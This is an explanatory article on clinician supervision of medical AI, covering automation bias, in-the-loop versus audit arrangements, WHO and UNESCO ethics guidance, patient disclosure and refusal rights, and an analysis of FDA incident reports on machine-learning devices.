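# Human oversight of clinical AI: why supervision and knowledge of a system's limits matter in medical decisions

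## What does it mean to keep a clinician in the loop?

Keeping a clinician in the loop usually means that a clinician reviews the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can change or reject it before it affects a patient's care. Much of this software is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

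The analysis opens with an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist) scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a nodule, or lump. The clinician judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The clinician can accept the flag, override it or look for more evidence.

Accepting means treating the nodule as a possible cancer. The next step is usually a biopsy, in which a clinician draws cells out through a thin needle for a pathologist to examine. If the nodule is really a cyst, the patient has that procedure, and perhaps others after it, unnecessarily. This is a real possibility with thyroid nodules in particular. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), reports that ultrasound can find them in up to 68% of people and that fewer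 than 10% are malignant. Most of those cancers are tiny, grow slowly and rarely shorten a life.

Overriding an AI output, which means rejecting or changing it, takes more effort here than accepting it. Toro-Tobon notes that the clinician would have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the clinician may be liable for the delay. Accepting a false alarm also harms the patient, but it is easier to defend.

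Further checking means gathering evidence that the tool did not have. Moorthy and colleagues would normally let a clinician discharge a patient whose nodule looks benign and causes no pressure symptoms. They would consider a needle sample if the vocal cord on the same side is paralysed or nearby lymph nodes look suspicious. A strong family history of thyroid cancer, radiation to the head or neck in youth, or a single nodule in a man under 35 would also favour sampling or follow-up. A clinician who prefers to wait would repeat the scan at 12 months, because most nodules, benign or malignant, change little before then. These checks may still not give a correct or definite answer. Moorthy and colleagues put the rate of missed cancers among samples that pathologists read as benign at up to 5%, and they accept that up to 15% of samples may yield no diagnosis.

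### What the clinician sees

The thyroid tool is an image analysis tool, one of several kinds of clinical AI. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic tasks of image tools as segmentation, detection and classification. The clinician sees an outline around an organ or tumour, a box around a suspicious spot, or a label such as "benign" or "malignant". Some tools add a probability.

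Koios DS, a commercial program for breast and thyroid ultrasound, lets the physician override part of its analysis. According to the FDA (2026) clearance file for version 3.8, the physician marks the nodule on two views taken at right angles, and the software proposes a description of the nodule's composition, brightness, shape, margin and any bright specks inside it. The physician can edit each item. The program then converts the descriptions into a risk level under a standard scheme, such as TI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's points system. The software also makes a separate estimate directly from the image, which can add or subtract points, and the physician may leave it out. Changing a single description may alter the recommendation, since even small differences over brightness or margins can shift a nodule's score, according to *Agreement, Calibration, and Exploratory Performance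 of AI-Based Ultrasound in Thyroid Nodule Assessment*.

The same file describes a change relevant to the disputed cyst. TI-RADS treats a cystic or almost completely cystic nodule as benign and gives it no points for its other features. The previous version of Koios DS did not apply this rule automatically, so a cyst could receive points for those features. Version 3.8 applies the rule. The file also states the tool's intended use, meaning the task, patients and users for which the regulator authorised it. Koios DS is an aid for trained physicians examining adults aged 22 or older, and its labelling warns them not to base a patient's management on its analysis alone.

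A risk score is harder to check by looking. It estimates the chance of a future event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), from data in the patient's record. The clinician typically sees a number, or an alert that appears when the number passes a threshold. Accepting the score or alert might mean examining the patient sooner, ordering tests or starting treatment. A clinician can look at the same ultrasound image that the software analyzed, but a forecast has no equivalent, so the clinician has to judge it against the patient's present condition. Toro-Tobon points out that hospitals often develop these scores locally and that the scores often fall outside regulation, whereas diagnostic radiology software counts as a medical device.

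Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and produce written answers, are the newest group of AI systems used in clinical care. A clinician may describe a case and get a list of possible diagnoses, or ask a question about a patient's records, such as whether a thyroid cancer has progressed. The output reads like advice from a colleague, but many of these models were built for general use rather than for medicine.

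LLMs also draft visit notes, summaries and replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees a finished draft and accepts it by signing or sending it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change in the clinician's role, from making the decision or writing the message to reviewing what an AI system has produced. An omission in a draft is harder to catch than a false sentence, because the clinician has to remember what the patient said and notice that it is missing.

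### Approving, monitoring and auditing

The term "human in the loop" can cover arrangements that offer patients quite different protection. The main difference is whether a person looks at the output before or after it takes effect.

When clinicians approve every output, nothing reaches the patient until one of them has reviewed it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, give the examples of a deterioration alert that a clinician assesses before ordering tests, and a drafted message that a clinician reads before sending. Similarly, the flag in the endocrinologist's appointment has no effect on the patient until the endocrinologist acts on it.

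Under monitoring, the system acts first and a person steps in when something looks wrong. A conversational system might call patients to ask routine questions and pass some calls to a nurse. A clinician is not present in every conversation, so safety depends heavily on whether the system passes on the right ones. Some prediction models help by returning a form of "I don't know" when their training data do not represent the patient well enough. Staff must also find mistakes early enough to correct them.

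Auditing happens later still, when staff check a sample of completed cases for errors or patterns of error. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a product from Oxipit, a client of the consultancy, that reports normal chest X-rays and removes them from radiologists' worklists, while a person regularly audits a sample. An audit may come too late for a patient whose scan the software misread, but it can lead a hospital to change the software's threshold, restrict its use or withdraw it before more patients are harmed.

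Definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" vary. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, reserve "in the loop" for systems that need a person's participation to function, and use "on the loop" where a person monitors and may intervene. Poursoltan and colleagues also classify sampled review as "on the loop". By the definition at the start of this section, a clinician is in the loop only if they approve every output. A system whose output takes effect without a clinician first reviewing the case is autonomous, even if someone audits it every week.

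Hospitals can combine the arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the tool's flags for each patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance over time. The clinician reviewing each patient's flags could not do the safety officer's job, because a slow decline in accuracy shows up only across many patients. The choice of arrangement also depends on what is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, recommends stronger control beforehand for diagnosis and treatment, and suggests that administrative work might need only a later audit.

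Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. Intervening requires enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. A clinician can lack either and still click "approve", which is why papers such as *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warn that a human checkpoint may be nominal.

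### Where the idea came from

Medicine borrowed the idea of keeping a human in the loop from engineering. Lazaros and colleagues trace it to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of the field's founders, saw that people working with machines need a way to observe what a machine is doing and act on it. Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with equipment and design it to suit them, took up the same problem in aviation, nuclear power and industry.

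People in those fields learned early that putting a person in charge of an automatic system does not ensure that the person will catch its failures. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

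Parasuraman and Riley had given researchers a vocabulary for such cases in 1997, in *Humans and Automation*. They distinguished four things:

- Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it.
- Abuse is what designers and managers do when they automate a task without proper regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

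In the thyroid clinic, misuse would be ordering a biopsy of an obvious cyst because the software flagged it. Disuse would be ignoring the software altogether after a run of false flags. Abuse might be a manager's decision to install the tool and shorten appointments because of it, leaving the endocrinologist too little time to examine a disputed nodule.

Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" to mean trusting a system too much, which is narrower than the everyday sense of operating a device wrongly or using it for a purpose its makers never intended. An endocrinologist can use the thyroid tool exactly as its label directs and still misuse it in their sense. They also held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a mistake that looks like the operator's fault may have begun with a decision about design or staffing.

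### When to rely on the output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, despite evidence against it. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, as when an endocrinologist sends a patient with a harmless cyst for biopsy because the software flagged it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no alert came, as when the endocrinologist passes over a nodule whose irregular margin would normally be worrying because the software rated it low-risk. AHRQ notes that people are more prone to automation bias under time pressure or a heavy workload. It distinguishes this bias from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when the system is usually right.

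Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, means ignoring or rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician goes against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance, often from automation bias | Appropriate reliance |

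The clinician has to decide whether to accept the software's advice before knowing whether it is correct. Observers also have trouble telling whether a clinician is using the software well. Poursoltan and colleagues caution that a clinician who agrees with it in almost every case may be relying on it appropriately or may have stopped checking. Even a shared mistake does not prove automation bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake unaided.

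How often a clinician should follow the tool's output depends partly on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. If a developer lowers the threshold for calling a nodule suspicious, the tool catches more cancers but also flags more harmless lumps, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

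Neither measure gives the endocrinologist the probability that a flagged nodule is cancer. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is. About 5–6% of thyroid nodules are cancerous, according to Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *Can AI help us to standardize ultrasound classification of thyroid nodules?*. If an imaginary tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% assessed 1,000 nodules, 50 of them cancers, it would flag 45 of the cancers and miss 5. It would also flag 190 of the 950 benign nodules. So 45 of its 235 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 19%.

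Four in five of the imaginary tool's flags would be false alarms, even though its accuracy sounds respectable. Parasuraman and Riley saw this as a common route to disuse, in which designers set the balance between false alarms and missed cases without considering how rare the condition is, and operators start ignoring the alarms. An endocrinologist who dismissed every flag would be right about 81% of the time but would dismiss all 45 cancers the tool had found.

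## Why should an informed clinician supervise medical AI?

Four main ethical arguments support having an informed clinician supervise medical AI: the clinician may prevent harm, someone must answer to the patient, treatment depends on the patient's values, and nobody should act on a tool whose limits they do not understand. Some of these arguments support having a human make a decision about each patient, while others require only that people govern the system by choosing it, limiting its use and withdrawing it if it fails. The main international guidance is somewhat unclear about which of the two it requires.

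### What the WHO and UNESCO recommend

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the ethics of AI for health, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022) later reissued. The guidance's first principle is that humans should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The WHO lets the amount of oversight depend on a system's risks, provided it is always meaningful. People might decide whether to use AI for a particular decision, vary how much discretion the clinician keeps, or ask for ranked options instead of a single answer. Clinicians should be able to override the system.

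None of this clearly requires a clinician to decide every case. According to a later passage in the WHO guidance, using AI to make specific, well-defined decisions "may be entirely justified" if compelling clinical evidence shows that it performs the task better than a human.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is stricter about AI in medicine than about AI in general. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The general principles allow people to cede control to AI in limited contexts, as long as humans keep ultimate responsibility. As a rule, though, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and humans also need to make the final decision when it would be hard to reverse. UNESCO includes no such qualifications in the section on health, where it asks governments to ensure that the "final decision of diagnosis and treatment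 are taken always by humans", with AI assisting. Read literally, that rules out software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, however accurate it is.

Neither document is legally binding. Whether UNESCO's "always" is justified depends on how far the four arguments reach.

### Avoiding harm

The most familiar argument starts from what the system does not know.

1. Clinicians should protect patients from avoidable harm.
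2. An AI system works from the data it receives, and those data may lack a fact that makes its recommendation unsafe for this patient.
3. A clinician who examines and talks to the patient can often discover that fact.
4. Therefore, a clinician should review the recommendation before it affects the patient.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give an example from discharge planning, in which staff decide when a patient can leave hospital and what care they will need afterwards. An algorithm might recommend that a patient who cannot walk on level ground go home and have physical therapy there. That may be reasonable based on the medical record alone, but the patient lives in a building without a lift, with stairs at the entrance and up to the bedroom. A nurse who asked about the patient's home would quickly learn this. Janhonen and colleagues connect the example to a lawsuit accusing the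 insurer UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest discharge plan.

The argument is convincing when important facts are likely to be missing and the reviewer can learn them. A radiologist who reads scans from another city may know no more about the patient than the software does. Sometimes the hospital can supply the missing information directly, for instance by adding a question about stairs to the data the algorithm receives. Clinicians also make errors when they review, and the WHO guidance accepts that human decisions can be worse, less fair and more biased than a machine's. So concern about harm supports review where context matters and the review does more good than harm, but not in every case regardless of the results.

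### Answering to the patient

A patient who comes to harm will want to know why, and who is responsible.

1. Patients deserve reasons for decisions about their care, and someone who accepts responsibility for those decisions.
2. An AI system can generate an explanation, but it cannot accept blame, apologise or make amends.
3. Therefore, a person or an institution must answer for every decision that involves the system.

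This conclusion does not require a clinician to decide each case, because a hospital can also answer for the decision, as hospitals already do for much automated work. Doctors do not repeat each measurement from an automated blood analyser, for example. The WHO holds that institutions have a duty to take responsibility for the decisions their algorithms make, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work. UNESCO likewise allows responsibility to rest with a person or a legal entity, such as a hospital or company.

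Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, defends the stronger view that the clinical expert should keep both the authority to decide and the accountability. This view has some merit, because only a clinician who knows the patient can explain why a biopsy makes sense in their case. A manufacturer can explain how it tested a thyroid tool, and a hospital can explain why it bought one, but neither can give the patient that explanation. The clinician may not need to have approved the output beforehand, though, since they could also go through the case when the patient asks.

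A clinician who approves outputs needs real control over them, or the arrangement only provides someone to blame. Janhonen and colleagues use the term "decision substitution" for a tool that vendors sell as decision support but that in effect makes the decision. They ask whether a person could assess all the factors behind the recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. If nobody could, a clinician's approval does not make the decision theirs, and assigning responsibility for the consequences becomes impossible. The WHO guidance gives similar reasons for not holding clinicians solely accountable: they do not control the recommendation, they may not understand how the system reached it, and the hospital may have chosen the tool for them. The WHO also opposes exempting them completely, because they might then approve whatever the machine recommends without checking it.

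Patients may need less technical reasons than the debate about "black box" AI suggests. Doctors use some treatments before anyone knows how they work. Similarly, the WHO suggests that explaining how developers validated a system, and whether this use falls within the range where it is reliable, may matter more than explaining how it reached a particular answer. Some members of the public seem to have similar priorities. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 participants who met over five days, that favoured accuracy over explainability in the health care scenarios they considered. Their preference is a reason not to assume that every patient requires a full explanation, although 36 jurors cannot settle the question for everyone else.

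### The patient's values

Even a system with all the medical facts would not know what a particular patient wants from treatment.

1. The best treatment for a patient depends partly on what that patient values.
2. A patient's record rarely contains those values, and they can change, so someone has to ask.
3. A tool's recommendations already favour some outcomes over others.
4. Therefore, someone must find out what the patient values, and check the recommendation against it, before treatment begins.

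Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives examples of tools with values built into them. IBM's Watson for Oncology prioritized longer life over quality of life when recommending cancer treatments. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses to keep blood sugar under control. Tight control can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and some patients would rather reduce that risk even if their average readings were worse.

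Diagnostic tools contain value judgements too. Whoever set the threshold at which thyroid software flags a nodule as suspicious also chose a balance between missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. A patient who is terrified of cancer might want a lower threshold than one who dreads needles and surgery.

This is the strongest of the four arguments for having a human decide in each patient's case, though the person deciding should mainly be the patient. The clinician's role is to explain the options, notice misunderstandings and make sure that the priorities built into the software have not replaced the patient's. An LLM could perhaps ask some of the questions. The argument barely applies to outputs that involve no real choice, such as an outline of the liver on a scan.

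Hatherley thinks that built-in values pose little threat to patients' autonomy as long as the tool only assists the doctor. A medical textbook can favour tight blood sugar control just as DreaMed's software does, and doctors still manage to discuss the alternatives. This argument is sound if the doctor knows which outcomes the tool favours. Otherwise, the doctor could pass on the tool's priorities as if they were medical facts.

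### Knowing the tool's limits

The argument from professional competence concerns the supervisor more than the system.

1. A clinician should not act on evidence whose reliability they cannot judge.
2. To judge an AI output, a clinician has to know what the tool is for, which patients its developers tested it on and where it tends to fail.
3. Therefore, a clinician who lacks this knowledge should not act on the output.

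Janhonen and colleagues describe how doctors harmed patients by relying on X-rays without knowing the limits of the data used to interpret them. Doctors investigating sudden infant deaths came to believe that an enlarged thymus, a gland in the chest, was blocking the babies' airways. Their idea of a normal thymus came from dissections of infants from poor families, whose glands had shrunk through disease and malnutrition, so healthy glands looked too big. Doctors irradiated thousands of patients to shrink the gland, which greatly raised the patients' risk of thyroid and breast cancer.

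Those doctors could look at every baby and every image, but this did not help because the mistake was in the reference data they all shared. An AI model can have the same flaw if its developers built it on data from unrepresentative patients. A clinician who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice the flaw unless someone tells them where the data came from.

The output can also omit information the clinician needs. Gitau works on software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, so a few borderline cells can matter. The software might give a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell, yet display only "plasma cell". A pathologist who did not know this would give the uncertain result the same weight as a clear one.

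Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that meaningful oversight requires a person's presence, competence and "epistemic independence", the ability to reach their own judgement. They list four questions that technical performance alone cannot answer: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in this setting. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tested whether clinicians who work through the questions make better decisions.

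It is more reasonable to expect clinicians to know a tool's purpose, evidence and weak points than to understand the inner workings of its algorithm. If they had to understand the algorithm, almost nobody could use these tools, and by the same standard doctors would have to give up some drugs. The argument shows that whoever relies on a tool must know its limits, not that a clinician must review every case. Knowing the limits matters even more for a committee that lets a system run unsupervised, because no clinician will be there to catch its mistakes.

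The arguments therefore don't fully support UNESCO's "always". They strongly support involving a human in choosing a treatment, where missing facts and the patient's values both matter. For a narrow task such as measuring an organ or sorting clearly normal scans, they show only that a competent person must govern the tool and be accountable for it.

### If the system alone does better

The most serious objection to mandatory supervision is that it could harm the patients it is meant to protect. The WHO guidance itself states that where machines decide faster and more accurately than humans, leaving decisions to humans can cause some patients avoidable illness or death with no offsetting benefit.

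Supervision reduces the number of errors only if clinicians correct more mistakes than they introduce by changing the system's correct answers. For example, a system might be wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If the supervising clinician corrects 30 of those mistakes but also changes 38 of the 950 correct answers (4%) to wrong ones, the supervised system makes 58 errors, eight more than the system alone.

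In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones, supervision reduces errors overall only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In the example, the clinician would have to change fewer than about 3.2% of correct answers to wrong ones. This limit gets stricter as the system improves. If the system's error rate fell to 1% and the clinician still caught 60% of the errors, the limit would be about 0.6%.

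Disagreements between a doctor and an algorithm are also hard to resolve. The WHO observes that the doctor cannot settle them by discussion, and that there is no clear rule for deciding which of the two is right. Always deferring to the algorithm would add nothing to accuracy, while the tool would be useless if the doctor always ignored it.

One reply in defense of supervision is that some errors do more harm than others. If the 30 mistakes the clinician caught were missed cancers and the 38 they introduced were unnecessary follow-up scans, patients may be better off with 58 errors than with 50. Hospitals should compare harm to patients, because error counts can misrepresent it.

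Another reply is that developers often judge whether a model is "better" by how well it matches experts' labels, and experts disagree. Gitau points out that experienced haematologists can differ over whether a borderline cell is a plasma cell, so a model with 94% accuracy on a test matches that test's labels 94% of the time but is not necessarily right about 94% of patients. This is a good reason for caution where diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement, but a weaker one where researchers can check the result against what later happened to the patient.

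Accountability and the patient's values are further reasons to keep people involved, but they do not fully answer the objection. A clinician can explain a result, take responsibility for the care that follows and ask what the patient wants without being able to change the system's reading of a scan. If letting clinicians change readings makes those readings worse, respect for patients is a poor reason to insist on it.

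If good evidence shows that a system alone produces better outcomes on a well-defined task, in patients like those it will be used on, it is hard to defend requiring a clinician to approve each output. Those who want to drop this requirement should have to produce that evidence, because a faulty system can repeat one mistake across every hospital that uses it. Even without the requirement, people still have to govern the system. The WHO recommends "human warranty", in which professionals, patients and designers agree on the critical points for human supervision during development and after deployment, though these need not include every case.

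### Too few clinicians to check everything

Another objection to requiring supervision is that there are not enough clinicians. In rural areas of Nigeria and India, health workers have used AI tools to detect oxygen deprivation in newborns and malaria in blood samples where no specialist was available. If a specialist had to approve each result, these patients would get no result. For them, an unsupervised tool should be compared with the care they would otherwise receive, which may be none.

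The WHO accepts part of this. According to its guidance, a use of AI that is not worth the risk in a rich country might be worth it in one that lacks the staff for the task or would otherwise rely on less accurate tests. The WHO also warns against diagnosing many people who then cannot get treatment.

One way to keep people in charge without a specialist in every clinic is for a government to certify tools before anyone uses them, and for local health workers to follow clear rules about when to refer a patient. But certification protects patients only if the regulator can test the tool properly. The WHO notes that regulators in low- and middle-income countries may lack the capacity or expertise to assess AI, and that suitable data on local patients may not exist.

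Richer health systems have a milder version of the problem. Reviewing outputs takes clinicians away from other work, and if a rule treats all outputs alike, they spend much of their review time on cases where review achieves little.

### Must patients be told?

The WHO would make the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment part of informed consent. In a case study in its guidance, three legal scholars imagine a system that recommends a drug and a dose for reasons the physician cannot follow. They say the physician should tell the patient about the system from the outset, explain its purpose and, as far as possible, how it works, and disclose weaknesses such as bias. UNESCO also holds that people should know when AI has informed a decision. In a 2023 survey of US adults cited in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, 62.7% rated it "very true" that notification of AI use in their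 care is important.

Hatherley argues that clinicians have no general duty to tell patients when they use AI for decision support. Telling patients may be wise or considerate, but in Hatherley's view a clinician does nothing wrong by not mentioning it.

Some ethicists argue that clinicians should tell patients when they use medical AI, because a tool may perform worse at a new hospital or for some ethnic groups. Hatherley replies that such a tool needs fixing, or a much narrower role, before clinicians use it on anyone. A warning would shift responsibility for the risk from developers, hospitals and regulators, who can reduce it, to the patient, who cannot. Hatherley also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.

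Others argue that AI use is material to consent, because many patients would choose differently if they knew about it. Hatherley answers that preferences alone cannot create a duty. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality. On this view, the survey result about what patients would like does not settle what clinicians owe them. Hatherley also compares AI to the other influences on a doctor's advice, a comparison borrowed from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen. Doctors draw on vague memories of lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and they do not list these influences for the patient.

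The comparison with a half-remembered lecture works for a tool that is one influence among many, but it fits decision substitution poorly, because a lecture does not produce a diagnosis that the doctor then signs. Hatherley's case covers only decision support, so it does not justify failing to tell patients about a system that acts without a clinician. Disclosure can also make care safer. For example, a patient who knows that an algorithm planned their discharge can ask whether it accounted for the stairs in their home.

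The better rule ties disclosure to how much the tool influences the decision. A doctor need not mention software that sharpens an image, but should tell a patient when an algorithm largely determined the diagnosis or when no clinician reviewed the case. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, recommends telling patients where AI is used in their care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. This is more useful than a line on a consent form saying the hospital uses AI. Hatherley is right, though, that disclosure does not make an unreliable tool acceptable, and that hospitals may be tempted to act as if it did.

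### Refusing AI and asking for a human

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers decisions that AI makes on its own, from a strong version, which covers any use of AI. Ploug and Holm defend the strong version by arguing that patients may act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few AI companies will dominate diagnosis.

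Hatherley finds this too broad. People also have rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers try to control costs, but they have no general right to treatment outside it. The strong right would also become impractical as manufacturers build AI into X-ray machines, MRI scanners and heart monitors, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment without it. These objections largely don't apply to the weak right, because most hospitals can still provide a human diagnosis to patients who want one.

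Yu supports a right to decline AI where that is legally and clinically feasible, but notes that the right means little if patients have no reasonable way to get care without AI. In an emergency, stopping to explain the choice could delay life-saving treatment. Unconscious patients, young children and people with delirium cannot exercise the right themselves, and their families may disagree about it. A teenager might be comfortable with AI when a parent is not.

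Human review is often easier to offer than care without AI. The patient accepts the hospital's use of the software but asks a clinician to reconsider a result. UNESCO recommends that people be able to put their case to a named member of staff who can review and correct the decision. To be useful, the review must re-examine the evidence, since a second person reading the same output would add little. If the system is more accurate than the reviewer, the review may lead to a worse decision. Competent patients may take that risk, just as they may refuse an effective drug, but a hospital needs a better justification for imposing it on everyone.

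Patients cannot individually refuse some uses of AI. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* gives the example of a patient who declines an AI tool during an appointment but remains in a referral queue that AI manages. Removing one person from that queue could change how long others wait. The paper therefore distinguishes "voice", meaning influence over a system's purposes and rules, from the ability to avoid the system or challenge its decisions. For unavoidable systems with serious consequences, it proposes giving representatives of the people affected the power to demand reconsideration or pause the system, subject to the law, but it would not give individual patients a veto over a shared service.

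## Do medical AI failures come mainly from the people who use it?

The ethical case for supervision treats clinicians as people who catch a system's failures. If clinicians mostly caused those failures, asking them to check more outputs would be an odd remedy. Someone who says that medical AI fails because of its users could mean any of three things:

- Most failures are use problems, meaning safety problems traced to how a person operated a device or what they used it for.
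- Most of the harm to patients comes from use problems.
- A use problem is more likely to harm the patient than a device problem, which is one traced to the device, including its hardware, data capture, software and algorithm.

Use problems account for a minority of the failures in incident reports to the US regulator. The reports suggest that use problems are more likely than other failures to do harm, though the way people report incidents probably exaggerates the difference. Whether use problems cause most of the harm depends on whether one counts a single model of breast X-ray machine.

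### What the incident reports show

The main evidence comes from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of incidents involving medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file a report when they suspect that a moderate- or high-risk device contributed to a death or injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that could have. Clinicians, patients and anyone else may report voluntarily.

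In 2023, four researchers in Australia published an analysis of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, the kind of AI that learns patterns from data. The FDA had no reliable list of such devices, so the team compiled a list of 508 candidates from published catalogues. They searched for reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021, then checked the approval documents and marketing material of each device they found. This left 266 reports about 25 devices, most of which worked with images.

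Two of the researchers classified every report independently and then agreed on a final answer, with a third helping to settle disagreements. They first classified the outcome for the patient. In 175 reports (66%) there was a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and in 43 (16%) someone was harmed. Another 11 were near misses in which a user caught the problem in time, for example by stopping an overdose of insulin or radiation.

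The researchers then assigned each report to one main cause. They used the root cause that the reporter had identified or, if there was none, the most important factor leading up to the event. They attributed 248 reports to device problems and 18 to use problems.

| Main cause | Reports | Reports of harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 (93%) | 33 | 13% |
| Use problem | 18 (7%) | 10 | 56% |
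| All | 266 | 43 | 16% |

Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (56% versus 13%, relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). But device problems were so much more common that they still accounted for 33 of the 43 harmful events (77%).

Most device problems had little to do with the algorithm. In 218 reports (82% of the total), the device had trouble capturing data. Usually it captured none, because a part broke, the machine moved unexpectedly or the scan stopped halfway. In 15 cases it captured flawed data, such as an image with a section missing. Only 25 reports (9%) concerned algorithm errors, in which the software processed its data and produced a wrong result, such as a higher insulin dose than expected or an inaccurate heart rate.

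The researchers attributed only 7% of the problems to how people used the devices, a small part of the 91% that algorithms did not cause. Of these 18 use problems, 11 were mistakes in operating a device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient badly. The other seven involved using a device against its instructions. Six of those seven concerned a heart monitor sold to consumers, including five cases in which people having a heart attack were reassured by it. Excluding those six consumer cases, a health professional's use was the main cause in at most 12 of the 266 reports, or under 5%.

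### One machine behind most of the reports

A single model of mammography machine, which takes X-rays of the breast, accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%). Most of its failures were mechanical and could also happen in a machine without AI. Parts came loose, the machine overheated, or the arm that holds the X-ray source moved on its own.

Without this model, 82 reports remain. Even if all 18 use problems involved other devices, they would make up 22% of the remainder. Algorithm errors would make up at most 25 of the 82, or 30%. Users still account for a minority of the failures, but their share could be three times the headline figure.

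The effect on the harm figures is larger. The mammography machine was involved in 26 of the 43 harmful events, and in 19 of those the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, typically because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. Only 17 harmful events involved other devices. Judging by the short descriptions in the published analysis, nine of these were use problems, which is just over half. (The tenth harmful use problem involved the mammography machine: someone entered incorrect data, and a biopsy marker ended up in the wrong place.)

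Nine out of 17 is far too few to show that most harm comes from users, and reclassifying one event would turn the majority into a minority. But the 77% figure is also weak evidence that devices cause most of the harm done by medical AI, because it largely reflects repeat scans on one machine.

Use problems are still more likely than device problems to cause harm when the mammography machine is excluded. On the same reading of the descriptions, about nine of 17 use problems with other devices caused harm, compared with about eight of 65 device problems, a ratio slightly above four.

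However, the reporting rules could also explain that ratio. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that could have hurt someone, even if nobody was hurt. If a clinician chooses the wrong setting on a working machine and the patient is fine, there has been no malfunction and probably no report. Harmless device problems are therefore much more likely to enter the database than harmless use problems. This would make use problems look more dangerous than they are, so the true ratio may be well below 4.2.

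### What the reports leave out

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports. Hospitals and other facilities filed 11, and 14 were voluntary. The researchers based their classification partly on the cause the reporter gave, so a manufacturer's opinion of who was at fault could affect the totals. Some manufacturers blamed users, writing that the system had worked as designed.

Mistakes by people are also sometimes coded as device malfunctions. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found many such reports in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. In one, the user of a blood glucose meter had used expired test strips. In another, software called HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, gave a negative result for a patient who later had serious chest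 pain and needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. The Australian team read the written accounts instead of relying on the FDA's codes, which should have helped them avoid some of these coding errors, but they could not check whether the accounts were true.

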